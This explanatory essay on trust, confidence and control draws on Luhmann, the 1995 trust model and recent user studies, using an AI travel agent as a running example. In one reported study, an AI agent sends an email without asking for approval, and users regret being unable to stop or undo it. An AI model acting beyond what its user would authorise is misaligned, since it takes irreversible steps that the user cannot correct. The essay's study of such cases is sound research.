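Trust and confidence can turn into each other when people's choices change. Elections give citizens a say over politicians they would otherwise have to put up with, which can turn political confidence into trust, at least among those whose party wins. If people come to believe that voting makes no difference, Luhmann says, their trust reverts to confidence. Accepting money is a matter of confidence, because people who take part in the economy have to do it, but saving money or investing it in a particular way takes trust.

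Luhmann allows that trust can be a matter of routine. On his account, it turns into confidence when a person believes that her own choice has no influence. A user may agonise over her first booking through an agent and give no thought to her hundredth, but if she knows that she could still book by hand, the hundredth can be as much an act of trust as the first. Routine could lead to confidence indirectly if she became so used to the agent that she no longer saw any alternative to it.

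### What the 1995 model takes over

Mayer and colleagues use Luhmann's distinction to clear up a confusion in earlier research. In 1960 the psychologist Morton Deutsch wrote that a trustor must have confidence in the other person's ability and intention to produce a benefit, and in 1980 Cook and Wall included confidence in other people's words and actions in their definition of trust. Mayer and colleagues argue that a trusting person recognises and accepts a risk, while a confident person does not. Their definition doesn't mention recognising risk, but the word "willingness" implies it, since nobody can be willing to accept a loss she has never imagined.

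The 1995 model puts less weight on the other half of Luhmann's idea, which is that the trustor could have done otherwise. Suppose a company makes an employee book all her travel through an AI agent. She knows it sometimes makes mistakes, but she has no alternative. On Luhmann's account, she faces a danger, and if she still expects a good booking, she has confidence in the agent. On the 1995 model, she may well trust it, provided she would be willing to let it book for her even if the company didn't require it.

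Researchers have since applied the distinction to AI, but with different wording. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (Peters and Visser, 2023) follows the 1995 paper closely. It describes a person who does not recognise and assume any risk as being in a situation of confidence, and warns that experimenters can easily mistake confidence for trust. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023), a survey of experiments on trust in AI, instead describes confidence as the situation in which no risk is present. That description leaves out the user who stands to lose $500 and has never thought about it, because a risk is present even though she does not recognise it.

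### Other meanings of "confidence"

*Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a report for the European Food Safety Authority, summarises a model by the risk researchers Siegrist, Earle and Gutscher. In this model, confidence is an expectation based on evidence such as experience and past performance, whereas social trust comes from judging that someone shares one's intentions and values. A user has confidence in this sense if she expects a good booking because the agent got her last 20 right. If she has also compared the agent carefully with the alternatives and seen that it could still fail, she trusts it in Luhmann's sense too. Social trust also influences confidence in their model, so a user who thinks the provider shares her values might judge the same 20 bookings more favourably.

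*Trusting autonomous vehicles as moral agents improves related policy support* applies this model to driverless cars but renames its "confidence" as "competence-based trust". A state that Siegrist and his colleagues contrasted with trust has become a kind of trust. Research on automation had mixed the two before. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues describe a definition by the engineer Bonnie Muir, who treated trust in automation as a composite of three expectations, which they summarise as

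T = E(P) + E(TCP) + E(FR)

Here P is the persistence of the natural and moral order, TCP is technically competent performance, and FR is fiduciary responsibility, which here means a duty to put another's interests before one's own. Muir based her definition on the sociologist Bernard Barber's work. The expectation of competent performance is close to what Siegrist and his colleagues call confidence, and the expectation that the world will carry on as usual resembles Luhmann's confidence. Luhmann objects that Barber sorts expectations by their content without explaining how people come to trust when they may be disappointed. A user could hold all three of Muir's expectations about a travel agent program without noticing that she might lose $500.

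Some writers say that confidence rests on the surrounding rules and institutions. *Data for sale*, which discusses sharing health data with companies, calls it something like "assured reliance". Someone who hires a lawyer can have confidence in the laws and norms that govern the profession without knowing anything about the lawyer. In the same way, a user may let an unfamiliar agent pay for a flight because she knows her card company refunds mistaken purchases. This differs from Luhmann's confidence, because she may have thought hard about the possible mistake and checked the refund rules for that reason.

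Das and Teng's *Between Trust and Control* (1998), a paper on alliances between companies, uses "confidence" to mean a firm's overall assurance that its partner will cooperate. That assurance comes from both trust and control. For example, a user may be confident that an AI agent will book the right flight partly because she trusts it and partly because a setting makes it ask her before it pays.

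Engineers also speak of *self-confidence*, a user's confidence in her own ability, such as a frequent flyer's belief that she could find the right flight without help. In machine learning, "confidence" can also mean a system's stated probability of being right, as when the agent gives a 92% probability that a fare is refundable. This figure is not an attitude towards anyone, and a researcher can check it by seeing whether about 92% of the fares given that probability are refundable. But it can change the user's attitude, because a user who had never thought about errors now learns that there is roughly an 8% chance of one.

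Confusing these senses of confidence can reverse a prediction. *HIV risk perception, trust and PrEP adherence*, a study of participants in a South African HIV prevention trial, uses the framework of trust, confidence and cooperation but describes confidence as belief in one's own abilities or those of one's team. A researcher who applied this description to AI agents would expect confident people to rely on agents less, but she would expect them to rely on agents more if she took confidence to mean an expectation based on the agent's record.

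### Self-confidence and delegation

Trust in a machine pushes a person towards using it, while confidence in oneself pushes a person towards doing the task alone. Lee and Moray (1994), cited by Visser and colleagues, found that operators did not use automation if they trusted it less than their own ability. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) examined both influences in an experiment with 240 adults in the United States. Participants completed ten rounds of each of three tasks: spotting grammar errors, planning a one-day trip and answering questions about pictures. In each round they either answered themselves or let an AI system answer for them.

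The simulated system gave scripted answers that were right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. After each round, participants saw the correct answer, then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the system was to be right next time and how confident they were in their own ability.

Biswas and colleagues found that participants delegated more when they thought the system was more accurate and less when they were more confident in themselves, even with the other rating held constant. With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the coefficients were 1.92 for belief in the system and −1.54 for self-confidence. For example, two users might both think that an agent has a 60% chance of planning a trip correctly, while one rates her own ability at 40 out of 100 and the other at 90. If the less confident user delegates half the time, these coefficients imply that the more confident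 one would delegate only about 32% of the time. A researcher who asked them only about the agent would predict the same choice from both.

This result doesn't establish Biswas and colleagues' conclusion that beliefs about the system matter more than self-confidence. The two coefficients differ in size by 0.38 and have standard errors of 0.32 and 0.34, so the two influences could easily be equally strong. Equal strength would be consistent with Gao and Lee's model, which gives trust and self-confidence the same weight.

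The experiment also shows that people form confidence from past performance imperfectly. Participants changed their ratings of the system only about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, would require. Their impressions also carried over from one task to another. A rating 10 points higher at the end of one task went with a rating about 3 points higher, on average, at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues count any carry-over as irrational. This seems too strict, because someone who has never seen a system plan a trip can reasonably be guided in part by how it handled grammar. But carry-over could still mislead a user whose agent writes excellent emails but chooses flights badly.

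Delegation in this experiment does not meet the 1995 definition of trust. Participants had little to lose beyond part of a bonus of up to £3, and they rated the system's accuracy, not their own willingness to bear a loss. The procedure also made confidence in Luhmann's sense almost impossible, because in every round participants had to consider how likely the system was to be right and whether they would rather answer themselves. The results therefore can't show how people behave when they don't consider either question.

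### The user who never thinks about errors

Suppose a user has booked her travel through the same agent for two years and has never considered that it might buy the wrong ticket. She could lose $500 on the next booking, and she acts exactly as a trusting user would. But on Luhmann's account she doesn't trust the agent, because she has never considered the risk. This is odd, since many people would call her the most trusting user of all.

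*Trust in the face of uncertainty* (Frederiksen, 2014) offers evidence for the ordinary view. Frederiksen interviewed 19 people in Denmark about their trust in friends, relatives, colleagues and strangers, and found that they rarely described trusting as a decision. When they described weighing a risk, they were usually deciding not to trust. One interviewee, Yvonne, had run out of petrol and accepted a lift from a stranger. She didn't wonder what might happen until she was sitting in his car, and then she asked him to pull over. By Frederiksen's definition, she trusted the driver until she saw the risk, whereas Luhmann's definition rules out trust before that point.

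Frederiksen's interviews do not settle what to say about AI agents. He left out trust in institutions and systems because he suspected that it feels different from trust in people. He also avoided asking interviewees to justify their trust, since that would have pressed them to produce reasons, but they may have left out real deliberation as a result. At least one interviewee also uses "trust" more broadly than Frederiksen does. Jack would lend his car without hesitation to his son but not to his sister or his daughter, yet he says he trusts his sister more than his daughter. Frederiksen classifies this comparison of the two women as a matter of risk, although Jack describes it as trust.

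Scholars often use "trust" and "confidence" interchangeably. *World Database of Trust* lists Barney and Hansen's 1994 definition of trust as mutual confidence that nobody will exploit one's vulnerability. Biswas and colleagues describe trust in automation as "a user's confidence that a system will perform as intended", and some questionnaires measure trust by asking people how confident they are. So the habitual user seems to count as confident but not trusting only because of how the two words are defined. Luhmann admits that the line between them is largely "a matter of definition", and says a visit to the doctor can count either as unavoidable confidence in the medical system or as a risky choice.

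His point about blame doesn't help to distinguish trust from confidence, because people sometimes judge a choice differently afterwards. Karen, another of Frederiksen's interviewees, let a woman she had never met take her children to buy ice cream. It didn't occur to her then that she might regret this, but she later called it "completely insane", even though nothing had gone wrong. A habitual user who loses $500 may likewise say that she should have checked the ticket. She would then be blaming herself, as a trusting person does, even though she hadn't known she was making a choice.

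Even so, it is useful to distinguish recognising a risk from overlooking it, whatever the two states are called, because they need different remedies. A user who knows that the agent can fail has some idea of how often it does. If she learns that it gets one in ten multi-stop trips wrong, she can revise her estimate and book those trips herself. A user who has never considered errors has no estimate to revise and is unlikely to look for one. She first needs something that makes her notice the possibility, such as a request to check the dates before the agent pays.

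Whether people have a choice also affects how they respond when they lose trust or confidence. Luhmann argues that people who lose trust withdraw from the activity, for instance by not investing or by putting off medical treatment. People who lose confidence in something they can't avoid become dissatisfied or alienated, but this may have no immediate effect on the system. A private customer who stops trusting her AI travel agent can go back to booking trips herself. An employee who has to use one will probably keep using it and complain, so her company could conclude from its usage figures that nothing is wrong.

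Trust and confidence are hardest to tell apart when a user knows about a risk but isn't thinking about it. Many AI products carry a notice that they can make mistakes. A user may have read it and would agree if asked, but she doesn't think of it while she is booking. Luhmann doesn't make clear whether trust requires her to think of the possibility when she acts or only to be aware of it in general. General awareness is probably the better standard for AI agents, because it fits his claim that trust can be routine. Confidence would then describe only users who would be surprised to learn that the agent can fail. Researchers would have trouble identifying them, however, because asking a user whether the agent might be wrong could give her the idea.

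## How does trust differ from feeling in control?

A user who knows that her AI travel agent makes mistakes may still give it her card because she thinks she could step in if something went wrong. This belief is an example of perceived control, which Detweiler and Broekens define in *Trust in Online Technology* as the power a trustor thinks she has to influence or direct the trustee's actions. Software users also count on being able to undo actions, so it helps to divide perceived control over an AI agent into three beliefs: that the user can steer the agent, that she can stop it, and that she can undo what it did.

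### Steering, stopping and undoing

The user believes she can steer the agent if she thinks it will search only for direct flights when told to. She believes she can stop it if she thinks a button will halt it before it pays. She believes she can undo its work if she thinks the airline will refund a wrong ticket. She can have any of these powers without the others. If the agent pays within a second of finding a fare, she has no time to stop it, but she can still return a refundable ticket. If the agent is sending an email to her employer, she can dictate every word and cancel it before it is sent, but she can't take it back once he has read it.

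All three powers require the user to see what the agent is doing, since she can't stop a payment she doesn't know about. In the usability study *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), many participants were unsure how to work with an AI agent, and several asked for finer control or a way to pause or stop it. The researchers add that an agent can lose a user's trust if it starts a task that depends on her personal taste before confirming what she wants.

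### One's own power and the agent's

Perceived control is a belief about one's own power, while trust is a stance towards what is in someone else's power. Different evidence changes them. Suppose an agent books flights for a user. If she learns that the airline gives no refunds, she will feel less in control, although she has learned nothing about the agent. She will trust the agent less if she learns that it prefers flights that earn its provider a commission, even though she can cancel a ticket as easily as before.

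A user's feeling of control is easiest to distinguish from trust when it rests on something other than the agent's good conduct, such as a refund from her card company. Her belief that she can steer the agent is harder to separate from trust, because an instruction gives her control only if the agent understands it and acts on it. Part of her feeling of control is therefore an expectation about the agent. The same applies to a stop button that only sends the agent a request to stop.

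Trust and perceived control can each be high or low, which gives four combinations in the travel case.

| Trust | Perceived control | What the user believes | What she probably does |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The agent will book well, and she could cancel a bad ticket | Lets it book |
| High | Low | The agent will book well, but the ticket is non-refundable and she can't stop the payment | Lets it book anyway |
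| Low | High | The agent may favour flights that pay a commission, but it can't pay without her approval | Uses it and checks every fare |
| Low | Low | The agent may favour such flights, and she can't stop or reverse a payment | Books by hand if she can |

A user shows trust most clearly when she lets an agent buy a non-refundable ticket, because nothing else protects her. If she trusts the agent and also feels in control because she can cancel, either could be the reason she uses it. To tell which, an observer would need to know whether she would still hand over her card if she couldn't cancel.

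Some people use AI systems that they don't trust. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and observation. One of them, a medical student they call Sal, asked a chatbot for investment advice and noticed only after a long exchange that it had invented a key figure. He laughed this off, saying "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place". Beacock and colleagues, several of whom work for Google, think people keep using chatbots because they gain a sense of agency, meaning a general feeling of being able to shape their lives. The researchers distinguish this from the direct feeling of controlling an action. A user might feel that an AI travel agent lets her see more of the world without feeling that she controls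 how it books, so her continued use is not by itself evidence that she trusts it or feels in control of it.

Feeling in control is also different from being in control. Suppose the agent's stop button closes the chat window but the booking continues on the provider's server. A user who relies on the button could lose the full $500 while believing she could only lose less. She is mistaken about her own power to stop the booking, and she could make that mistake even if she thought poorly of the agent. She can also have control without feeling it, for instance if her card company would refund a mistaken purchase and she doesn't know that.

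Detweiler and Broekens may have given people control that they didn't feel they had. They built a website for a fictitious investment agent and gave some participants an undo function, which let them change the amount they had invested before fully committing it. They found no significant differences between the groups in perceived control, trust or anything else they measured. But only 26 people completed the experiment, and more than half spent less than a minute on the main screen, so some may never have noticed the undo function.

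### When trust rises and control falls

If trust and perceived control are different, something should be able to raise one while lowering the other. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) report such a case in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*. They showed people in the United Kingdom short descriptions of tax administration, welfare decisions and bail assessments. Some described human officials doing the work, while others described AI doing it and stressed the benefits. The analysis covered 1,198 people, each of whom read one description from each field. Average trust was 3.21 after descriptions of human officials and 3.71 after descriptions of beneficial AI. But people also felt a greater loss of control with AI, by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale.

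The experiment measured trust in the government, not in AI. Participants rated whether one can trust the government to act in citizens' best interests and to make "quick and good decisions". The second statement is close to what the favourable descriptions had just promised. The questions about control were whether "we are losing control" of the government's important decisions and whether anonymous forces decide things that affect one's life. They concern a citizen's power over the state, rather than a user's power to steer or stop an AI agent or undo its actions. The experiment shows that people can come to trust an institution more while feeling that they have less power over it.

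Other descriptions added one of three warnings to the benefits: that the government could become dependent on AI and lose its human expertise, making the change hard to undo; that people might be unable to fully challenge the AI's decisions; or that its decisions were hard to understand. Each warning reduced trust in the government below its level with human officials and raised the feeling of having lost control from 4.14 to about 5.4. So trust and perceived control fell together once people heard about the risks. Because the three warnings had nearly equal effects, the results don't show which kind of control matters most to people.

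### When the agent acts instead of advising

*When Interfaces “Act for You”* (2026) describes a laboratory experiment in which participants were asked about their trust in an AI shopping assistant. The 72 participants each completed three shopping tasks. In some tasks the assistant only recommended products, and in others it filled the basket, applied coupons and chose the delivery option. Participants could undo or edit anything it did. One group saw only brief messages about its actions, while the other also saw a preview of what it would do and the reason for it.

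Participants who received brief messages took about three minutes per task when the assistant only gave advice, and about 26 seconds less when it acted for them. But when it acted, their trust was 0.35 points lower on a five-point scale, and their perceived control was 0.61 points lower. Being able to undo the assistant's actions evidently did not make up for letting it act.

When the assistant acted, previews and reasons had a large effect. They raised trust by 1.51 points and perceived control by 0.81 points, although both groups had the same power to undo and edit. People can apparently feel more in control because they understand what is happening, even if they have no new way to intervene. Their actual control may also have improved a little, since people can use an undo button better when they know what the assistant has done.

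In tasks where the assistant only gave advice, previews and reasons raised trust by 0.55 points but had no reliable effect on perceived control, which differed by only 0.09 points (p = 0.45). These participants did all the clicking themselves, so they had little control left to gain. If the two sets of questions had measured a single attitude, both ratings should have risen.

Participants' behaviour did not simply follow their ratings. The odds that they would override the assistant were about three times as high when it acted as when it advised, and previews and reasons did not reliably change this. But an override does not necessarily show distrust, since someone who swaps a product may just prefer another colour.

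The exact figures need some caution because the researchers report an average of 5.18 for perceived transparency, which is impossible on the five-point scale they describe. Participants also made no real payments, so they had no money at risk. To measure perceived control, the researchers asked participants whether they felt in control, whether the outcome reflected their intentions and whether the assistant had reduced their control. They didn't ask separately whether participants thought they could steer the assistant, stop it or undo its actions, so it isn't clear which of these beliefs changed.

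A simple confirmation prompt had much less effect in an experiment reported in *Balancing automation and control* (Hennekeuser, Vaziri and colleagues, 2026). Employed adults in Germany used a chatbot to file a request for a business trip from Hamburg to Munich. One version filed the request as soon as it had the details, and the other asked the participant to confirm them first. Hennekeuser and colleagues analysed 462 responses, although their abstract gives 451 participants. They found no significant effect on trust or on perceived autonomy, which they measured with statements such as "I could control how the tasks were done". They found a difference between the two versions only when they analysed five ratings together, and it barely reached significance (p = 0.047).

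Confirmation prompts may still be useful despite this result. Participants were playing a fictional employee and had gone to the chatbot to file the request, so they lost nothing when it filed the request without asking. A user whose agent is about to spend $500 on a non-refundable ticket has more reason to care whether it asks.

### Regret after delegating

People had much stronger views about confirmation when an agent sent an email for them. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) asked 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech to complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands, edit files and send messages. All had used ChatGPT, but none had used an agent of this kind. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how successful the agent was, how much they trusted it and how much they wanted it to ask before acting. The table gives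 the averages.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Writing and sending an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Comparing three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Planning a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Checking which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Pochampally and colleagues designed the file check to be the highest-stakes task, but students felt about it much as they did about planning a schedule. The agent only identified the right file, so a student could check its answer before submitting anything. With the email, the agent sent the message itself, and nobody could take it back. All 20 students complained that the agent hadn't asked first, and 18 wanted to see a preview.

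Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction *delegation regret*. The user regrets that the agent did something she would not have authorised, even if it did it well. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written but still thought it should have paused, because "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context". Luhmann describes a different regret, in which a trusting person is disappointed and wishes she had chosen differently. A user can feel delegation regret even about a good email, because she has found out too late that she could neither stop nor undo it.

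Delegation regret starts as a loss of control, but it can also damage trust. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that staying within what a user has authorised is a matter of integrity, one of the three qualities in the 1995 model. A student who thinks the agent should have asked first may therefore judge it less trustworthy, even if it writes well.

The evidence that students regretted the missing approval rather than the quality of the work is weaker than Pochampally and colleagues suggest. Students rated the email as the least successful of the five tasks, so some of the drop in trust may reflect poor writing. The email was also the only task in which the agent contacted another person, and Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of contacting someone from the effect of the email being irreversible.

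No student used a version of the agent that asked first, so the study can't show whether a confirmation step would have raised trust. Such a step might also give users less control than they expect. Pochampally and colleagues cite a study by Virk and Liu in which non-programmers often missed critical flaws in data analyses coded by an AI system, even after being warned that it makes mistakes. Similarly, a user who approves every booking can stop the agent, but won't know to do so if they don't notice a wrong date.

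### More trust or less exposure?

People can be much more willing to use a model when they have some control over its forecasts. In an experiment that predates AI agents, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*) asked 288 people to predict how 20 high-school students had ranked on a maths test, with a bonus of up to $5 for accuracy. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they learned was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Among those who had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose it. The share was 76% among those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% among those who could overrule half of the forecasts.

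In a second experiment, with 816 people online, Dietvorst and colleagues varied how much participants could adjust the model's forecasts. Of those who couldn't adjust them, 47% chose to use the model, compared with 71% of those who could change each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 71% with a limit of 5, and 68% with a limit of 2. People seemed to want some control but not to care much about the amount.

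There are two obvious explanations for why people use a system more when they can adjust it or approve what it does. They may trust it more, or they may trust it as little as before but have less to fear from it. Detweiler and Broekens give a formula that makes the second explanation precise:

T = G(1 − C)[(1 − A) + (1 − B)] − P

Here T is the trust a person *needs* before she will depend on the trustee, not the trust she has. G is the importance of her goal, C her perceived control, A and B the ability and benevolence she sees in the trustee, and P her propensity to trust. If her perceived control rises from 0 to 0.5, the first part of the formula halves, although her opinion of the trustee hasn't changed. The formula is theoretical, and their small experiment didn't confirm it, but it shows how a button that makes people feel in control could lead them to use an agent more without trusting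 it more.

The travel case gives the same result in dollars. Suppose the user is 88% sure that the agent will book well, with $50 to gain and $500 to lose. She would lose an average of $16 per booking (0.88 × 50 − 0.12 × 500), so she declines. The provider then adds an approval button, and she expects to catch half of the bad bookings before the agent pays. She would now gain an average of $14 per booking (0.88 × 50 − 0.06 × 500), so she starts using the agent, even though she still thinks it will choose badly 12% of the time.

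This calculation doesn't explain all of what Dietvorst and colleagues found. Participants who could move each forecast by only 2 percentiles could reduce the model's average error by at most 2 percentiles, and so add at most 10 cents to their bonus. Such a small reduction in exposure can hardly account for a rise in use from 47% to 68%. Participants may have overestimated how much their adjustments would help, or they may have valued having a say for its own sake. *Power Calibration and Delegation in Human–Agentic AI Interaction* (Nguyen and Nallaperuma, 2026) proposes a mechanism for AI agents that would fit the second possibility. In its model, which the paper doesn't test, an agent's autonomy can either offer the prospect of a reward, which builds trust, or threaten the user's control, which provokes resistance. Being able to make small adjustments might remove that threat without changing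 trust.

The evidence on whether participants thought better of the model is mixed. In their first two experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues found no interesting differences between the groups in their confidence in the model or their estimates of its accuracy, which suggests that control made people use the model more without improving their opinion of it. In a third experiment, with 818 people, some participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged while others could adjust them. Those who could adjust the forecasts were more likely to believe afterwards that the model was better than they were, and more likely to choose an algorithm for the next round. This could be a gain in trust, but everyone could choose an adjustable version in that round, so participants may have become more willing to use an algorithm without becoming more willing to accept one they couldn't correct.

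To distinguish greater trust from lower exposure, researchers would have to take the control away. They could randomly give users an AI travel agent with or without an approval button and let both groups make several bookings. They would then offer everyone one more booking with no button, no refund and the same $500 at stake, and make sure everyone understood these terms. If the users who had previously had the button accepted more often, their experience with it had raised their trust. If they did not, the button had probably raised use only by limiting what they could lose, or thought they could lose.

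The researchers would also need a group that sees the agent's plans but can't reject them, because people who can reject a plan usually also see what's in it. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) describes earlier work in which people gave an AI agent everyday tasks, such as booking flights, and could inspect its plan and intervene. Their trust fell easily when the plan was only superficially plausible. A user who approves ten bookings learns how good the agent's choices are, which could change how much she trusts it even if she never rejects one. Comparing her with someone who saw the same ten plans but couldn't reject them would show whether the power to refuse had a separate effect.

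## Does trust take the place of control?

An approval button can lead a user to rely on an AI agent without trusting it any more than before. Some management scholars generalize from cases like this and think trust and control are substitutes, so someone who has more of one needs less of the other. Control here means actual ways of monitoring, limiting, correcting or reversing what the trustee does, whether or not the trustor feels in control. Other scholars think that trust and control strengthen each other, or that control damages trust. Some philosophers go further and say that a person who checks on someone doesn't trust him.

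### The substitution argument

The argument that trust takes the place of control starts with a person who needs something from someone else and runs the risk that he will let her down. She can reduce the risk by controlling him, for instance by watching him work or limiting what he can spend, or she can accept it because she trusts him. But control takes time and money, and it is never complete, since nobody can watch everything or write a rule for every case. If she goes ahead, she has to trust him with whatever risk remains. The more she trusts him, the less she needs to control him.

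Mayer and colleagues wrote in 1995 that in self-directed teams "trust must take the place of supervision". This describes what such teams need, but they may not get it. A company that can't supervise its employees may leave people it distrusts unsupervised and hope for the best.

In 2007, Schoorman, Mayer and Davis added control to their model of trust. When the risk a person perceives is greater than her trust, control can lower that risk to a level she is willing to take.

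Suppose the AI travel agent could lose the user $500, but she trusts it only enough to accept an exposure of $100. If she gives it a card with a $100 spending limit, the most it can lose her is $100, so she goes ahead. More generally, she goes ahead if

L − C ≤ W

where L is the largest loss she could suffer without controls, C is the part of that loss her controls prevent, and W is the exposure she will accept because she trusts the agent. Here 500 − 400 = 100. If good experience raised W to $300, she could raise the card's limit to $300, and her controls would have to prevent a loss of only $200. Each extra dollar of exposure she accepts replaces a dollar of control.

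The spending limit closes the gap without changing her trust, since she would still be willing to risk only $100 without it. The limit also doesn't make trust unnecessary, because a user who didn't trust the agent with any money would need a limit of $0, and then the agent couldn't buy her a ticket.

Putting a dollar figure on trust simplifies the model and leaves out some of the drawbacks of control. A $100 limit rules out most flights, so the user gives up much of what she wanted the agent for. The limit doesn't stop the agent from forwarding a private message from her mailbox. It also works only if the card company enforces it, so she depends on the company as well as the agent.

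### Evidence from organisations

If the argument is right, people who trust more will control less, other things being equal. *Trust and Control Interrelations*, a 2007 review by Costa and Bijlsma-Frankema, cites one study that fits, in which Costa found that members of work teams who trusted one another cooperated more and monitored their colleagues less. But the review concludes that, despite various attempts, researchers had found no consistent evidence that trust and formal control replace each other.

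One reason may be that deals differ in how much is at stake. A company entering a $10 million alliance has more to lose than one placing a $10,000 order, so it may choose a partner it trusts more and also write a stricter contract. A researcher comparing the two deals would find more trust and more control in the larger one, even if each company would have written a looser contract with a partner it trusted more.

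Scholars who see trust and control as complements argue that each can strengthen the other. Clear rules and measures give people a track record by which to judge one another. A supplier can build a reputation for punctuality if its contract requires delivery by noon every Friday, but not if it promised only to deliver "soon". In the other direction, Costa and Bijlsma-Frankema cite research by Vryza and Fryxell, who found that control mechanisms were more effective where there was trust. Without trust, a firm that has to report to its partner may question the partner's motives and competence, and resist.

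Das and Teng argued in 1998 that firms gain assurance about a partner from both trust and control. In 2001 they proposed that the effect of control on trust depends on the type of control. Formal control, such as strict rules and targets, can undermine trust because people lose the freedom to decide what works best. Social control, which works through shared goals and norms, can build trust because it helps people understand one another. Costa and Bijlsma-Frankema report that Şengün and Wasti tested both claims in long-term supply agreements between pharmacies and drug warehouses in Turkey and confirmed them.

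It also matters whose trust researchers measure. The substitution argument concerns the person who does the checking, such as a manager who checks an employee's work less because he trusts her. Bijlsma-Frankema and Van de Bunt looked instead at subordinates' trust in their managers, and found that it was higher where the managers monitored more. Both findings could hold in the same office. An employee may take her manager's attention as a sign that he cares about her work, while he checks it mainly because he doubts her ability. Ferrin and colleagues, whose theory the 2007 review also describes, expect people to monitor less when they trust more. They think being monitored can either support or undermine a person's trust, depending on how she experiences it.

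*Electronic Performance Monitoring in the Digital Workplace*, a review of research, reports that electronic monitoring reduced employees' trust in a majority of studies. But other research in the review indicates that employees' trust in their organisation may rise if the employer tells them about the monitoring and its purpose in advance. The reviewers suspect that secrecy or poor communication does more damage than the technology.

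The same review notes that employers who have little trust in their employees monitor them more. If the monitoring makes employees less trusting and they cooperate less, the employer will see a reason to monitor them even more. *Responsible autonomy*, a study of professionals who worked remotely during the Covid-19 pandemic, cites a similar pattern described by Fox. He thought that routine jobs with little discretion brought tighter control and mutual distrust, while professionals with more autonomy could develop high trust with their employers. A survey taken at one moment would find low trust and tight control together in the routine jobs, but could not show which came first.

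More recent reviewers have stopped looking for a single relationship between trust and control. In *Rethinking Control and Trust Dynamics in and between Organizations*, Lumineau, Long and colleagues (2023) say that the two may complement, undermine or substitute for each other, and that the main challenge is finding out when each happens. They describe Bhardwaj and Sergeeva's study of Magnum Photos, a cooperative owned by its photographers. Photographers worry a great deal about misuse of their pictures. Magnum screens new members for shared values, defines their copyrights clearly and limits their autonomy. These controls help members interpret one another's behaviour in the same way, and the cooperative has lasted for more than 75 years.

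Magnum shows that control and trust can coexist for a long time, but it is weaker evidence that control creates trust. A cooperative that admits only people with the right values may have high trust because of whom it admitted, and might have had it even with looser rules. Magnum also survived, whereas cooperatives that tried similar rules and collapsed would be harder to study.

### When controls hide the trustee's motives

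Control can damage trust. Lumineau and colleagues cite the argument that some controls signal bad intentions and weaken people's own motivation to cooperate. For example, an employee who would gladly have stayed late to finish a report may go home at five once her manager starts logging her hours.

Control can also stop people from learning whom to trust. Lumineau (2017), in *How Contracts Influence Trust and Distrust*, names Malhotra and Murnighan among the scholars who think that contracts can crowd out trust. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Doing Away with Lawyers*, which describes their research, presents nonbinding contracts, such as informal verbal promises, as a possible solution. These set expectations that nobody can enforce, so people who meet them show that they meant well. Suppose a builder finishes a kitchen on time. If he had signed a binding contract, his customer can't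 tell whether he kept his word because he is honest or because she could have sued him. She would have better evidence of his honesty if he had only promised. Malhotra adds that very detailed contracts leave nonprofit managers no chance to go out of their way to cooperate.

Poppo and Zenger drew a more favourable conclusion about contracts. According to WashU's *Empirical research shows contracts form the basis for trust in business relationships*, a university news report, Zenger's survey of senior corporate managers confirmed his suspicion that contracts are important in generating trust. Both accounts could be correct. A contract may persuade a manager to deal with an unfamiliar supplier, and so give the supplier a chance to impress her, even though each punctual delivery is then less evidence that the supplier is trustworthy. But it is hard to separate, in a survey, a manager's trust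 in the supplier from her assurance that the courts would help her, which is not trust under the 1995 definition.

If people always attributed good behaviour to controls, they would sometimes give an honest trustee too little credit. Schweitzer, Ho and Zhang (2018), in *How Monitoring Influences Trust*, found the opposite error in repeated trust games, where one player gains by trusting another but can lose if the other exploits him. Trustees behaved well when they knew in advance that the trustor would monitor them, and exploited him when they knew he wouldn't. Trustors didn't expect trustees to be so strategic, so they took good conduct under monitoring as a sign of trustworthiness and trusted too much when they could no longer monitor.

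Monitoring therefore increased trust in this experiment, in that trustors were afterwards more willing to be vulnerable than the trustees' conduct justified. A researcher who measured only trust might take this as support for the view that control and trust are complements, even though the trustors would have done better had they trusted less.

### Can a person trust someone she checks?

Many philosophers would say that the trustors weren't trusting while they monitored. They think trust requires being open to betrayal, and that a person who monitors someone can be disappointed by him but not betrayed. Baltes and colleagues describe this "anti-monitoring" condition. The 1995 definition, by contrast, separates trust from monitoring, so a person can trust someone while monitoring him.

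The philosophers' claim seems too strong, because people can discover a betrayal by monitoring. A woman who learns of her husband's affair by reading his messages has good reason to feel betrayed. The philosophers could reply that she had already stopped trusting him when she began to read them. That is plausible in her case, but people also check for reasons unrelated to distrust. A shop owner may count every cashier's till at the end of the day, including that of a cashier he would trust with his house keys.

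The 1995 definition handles these cases better because it depends on what the trustor would do without the check. The shop owner would let his favourite cashier go home with the till uncounted, and the suspicious wife would not take her husband's word. Similarly, a user who opens every itinerary from her AI travel agent may be looking for mistakes, or she may want to know when her flight leaves. How often she opens them therefore doesn't show how much she trusts the agent.

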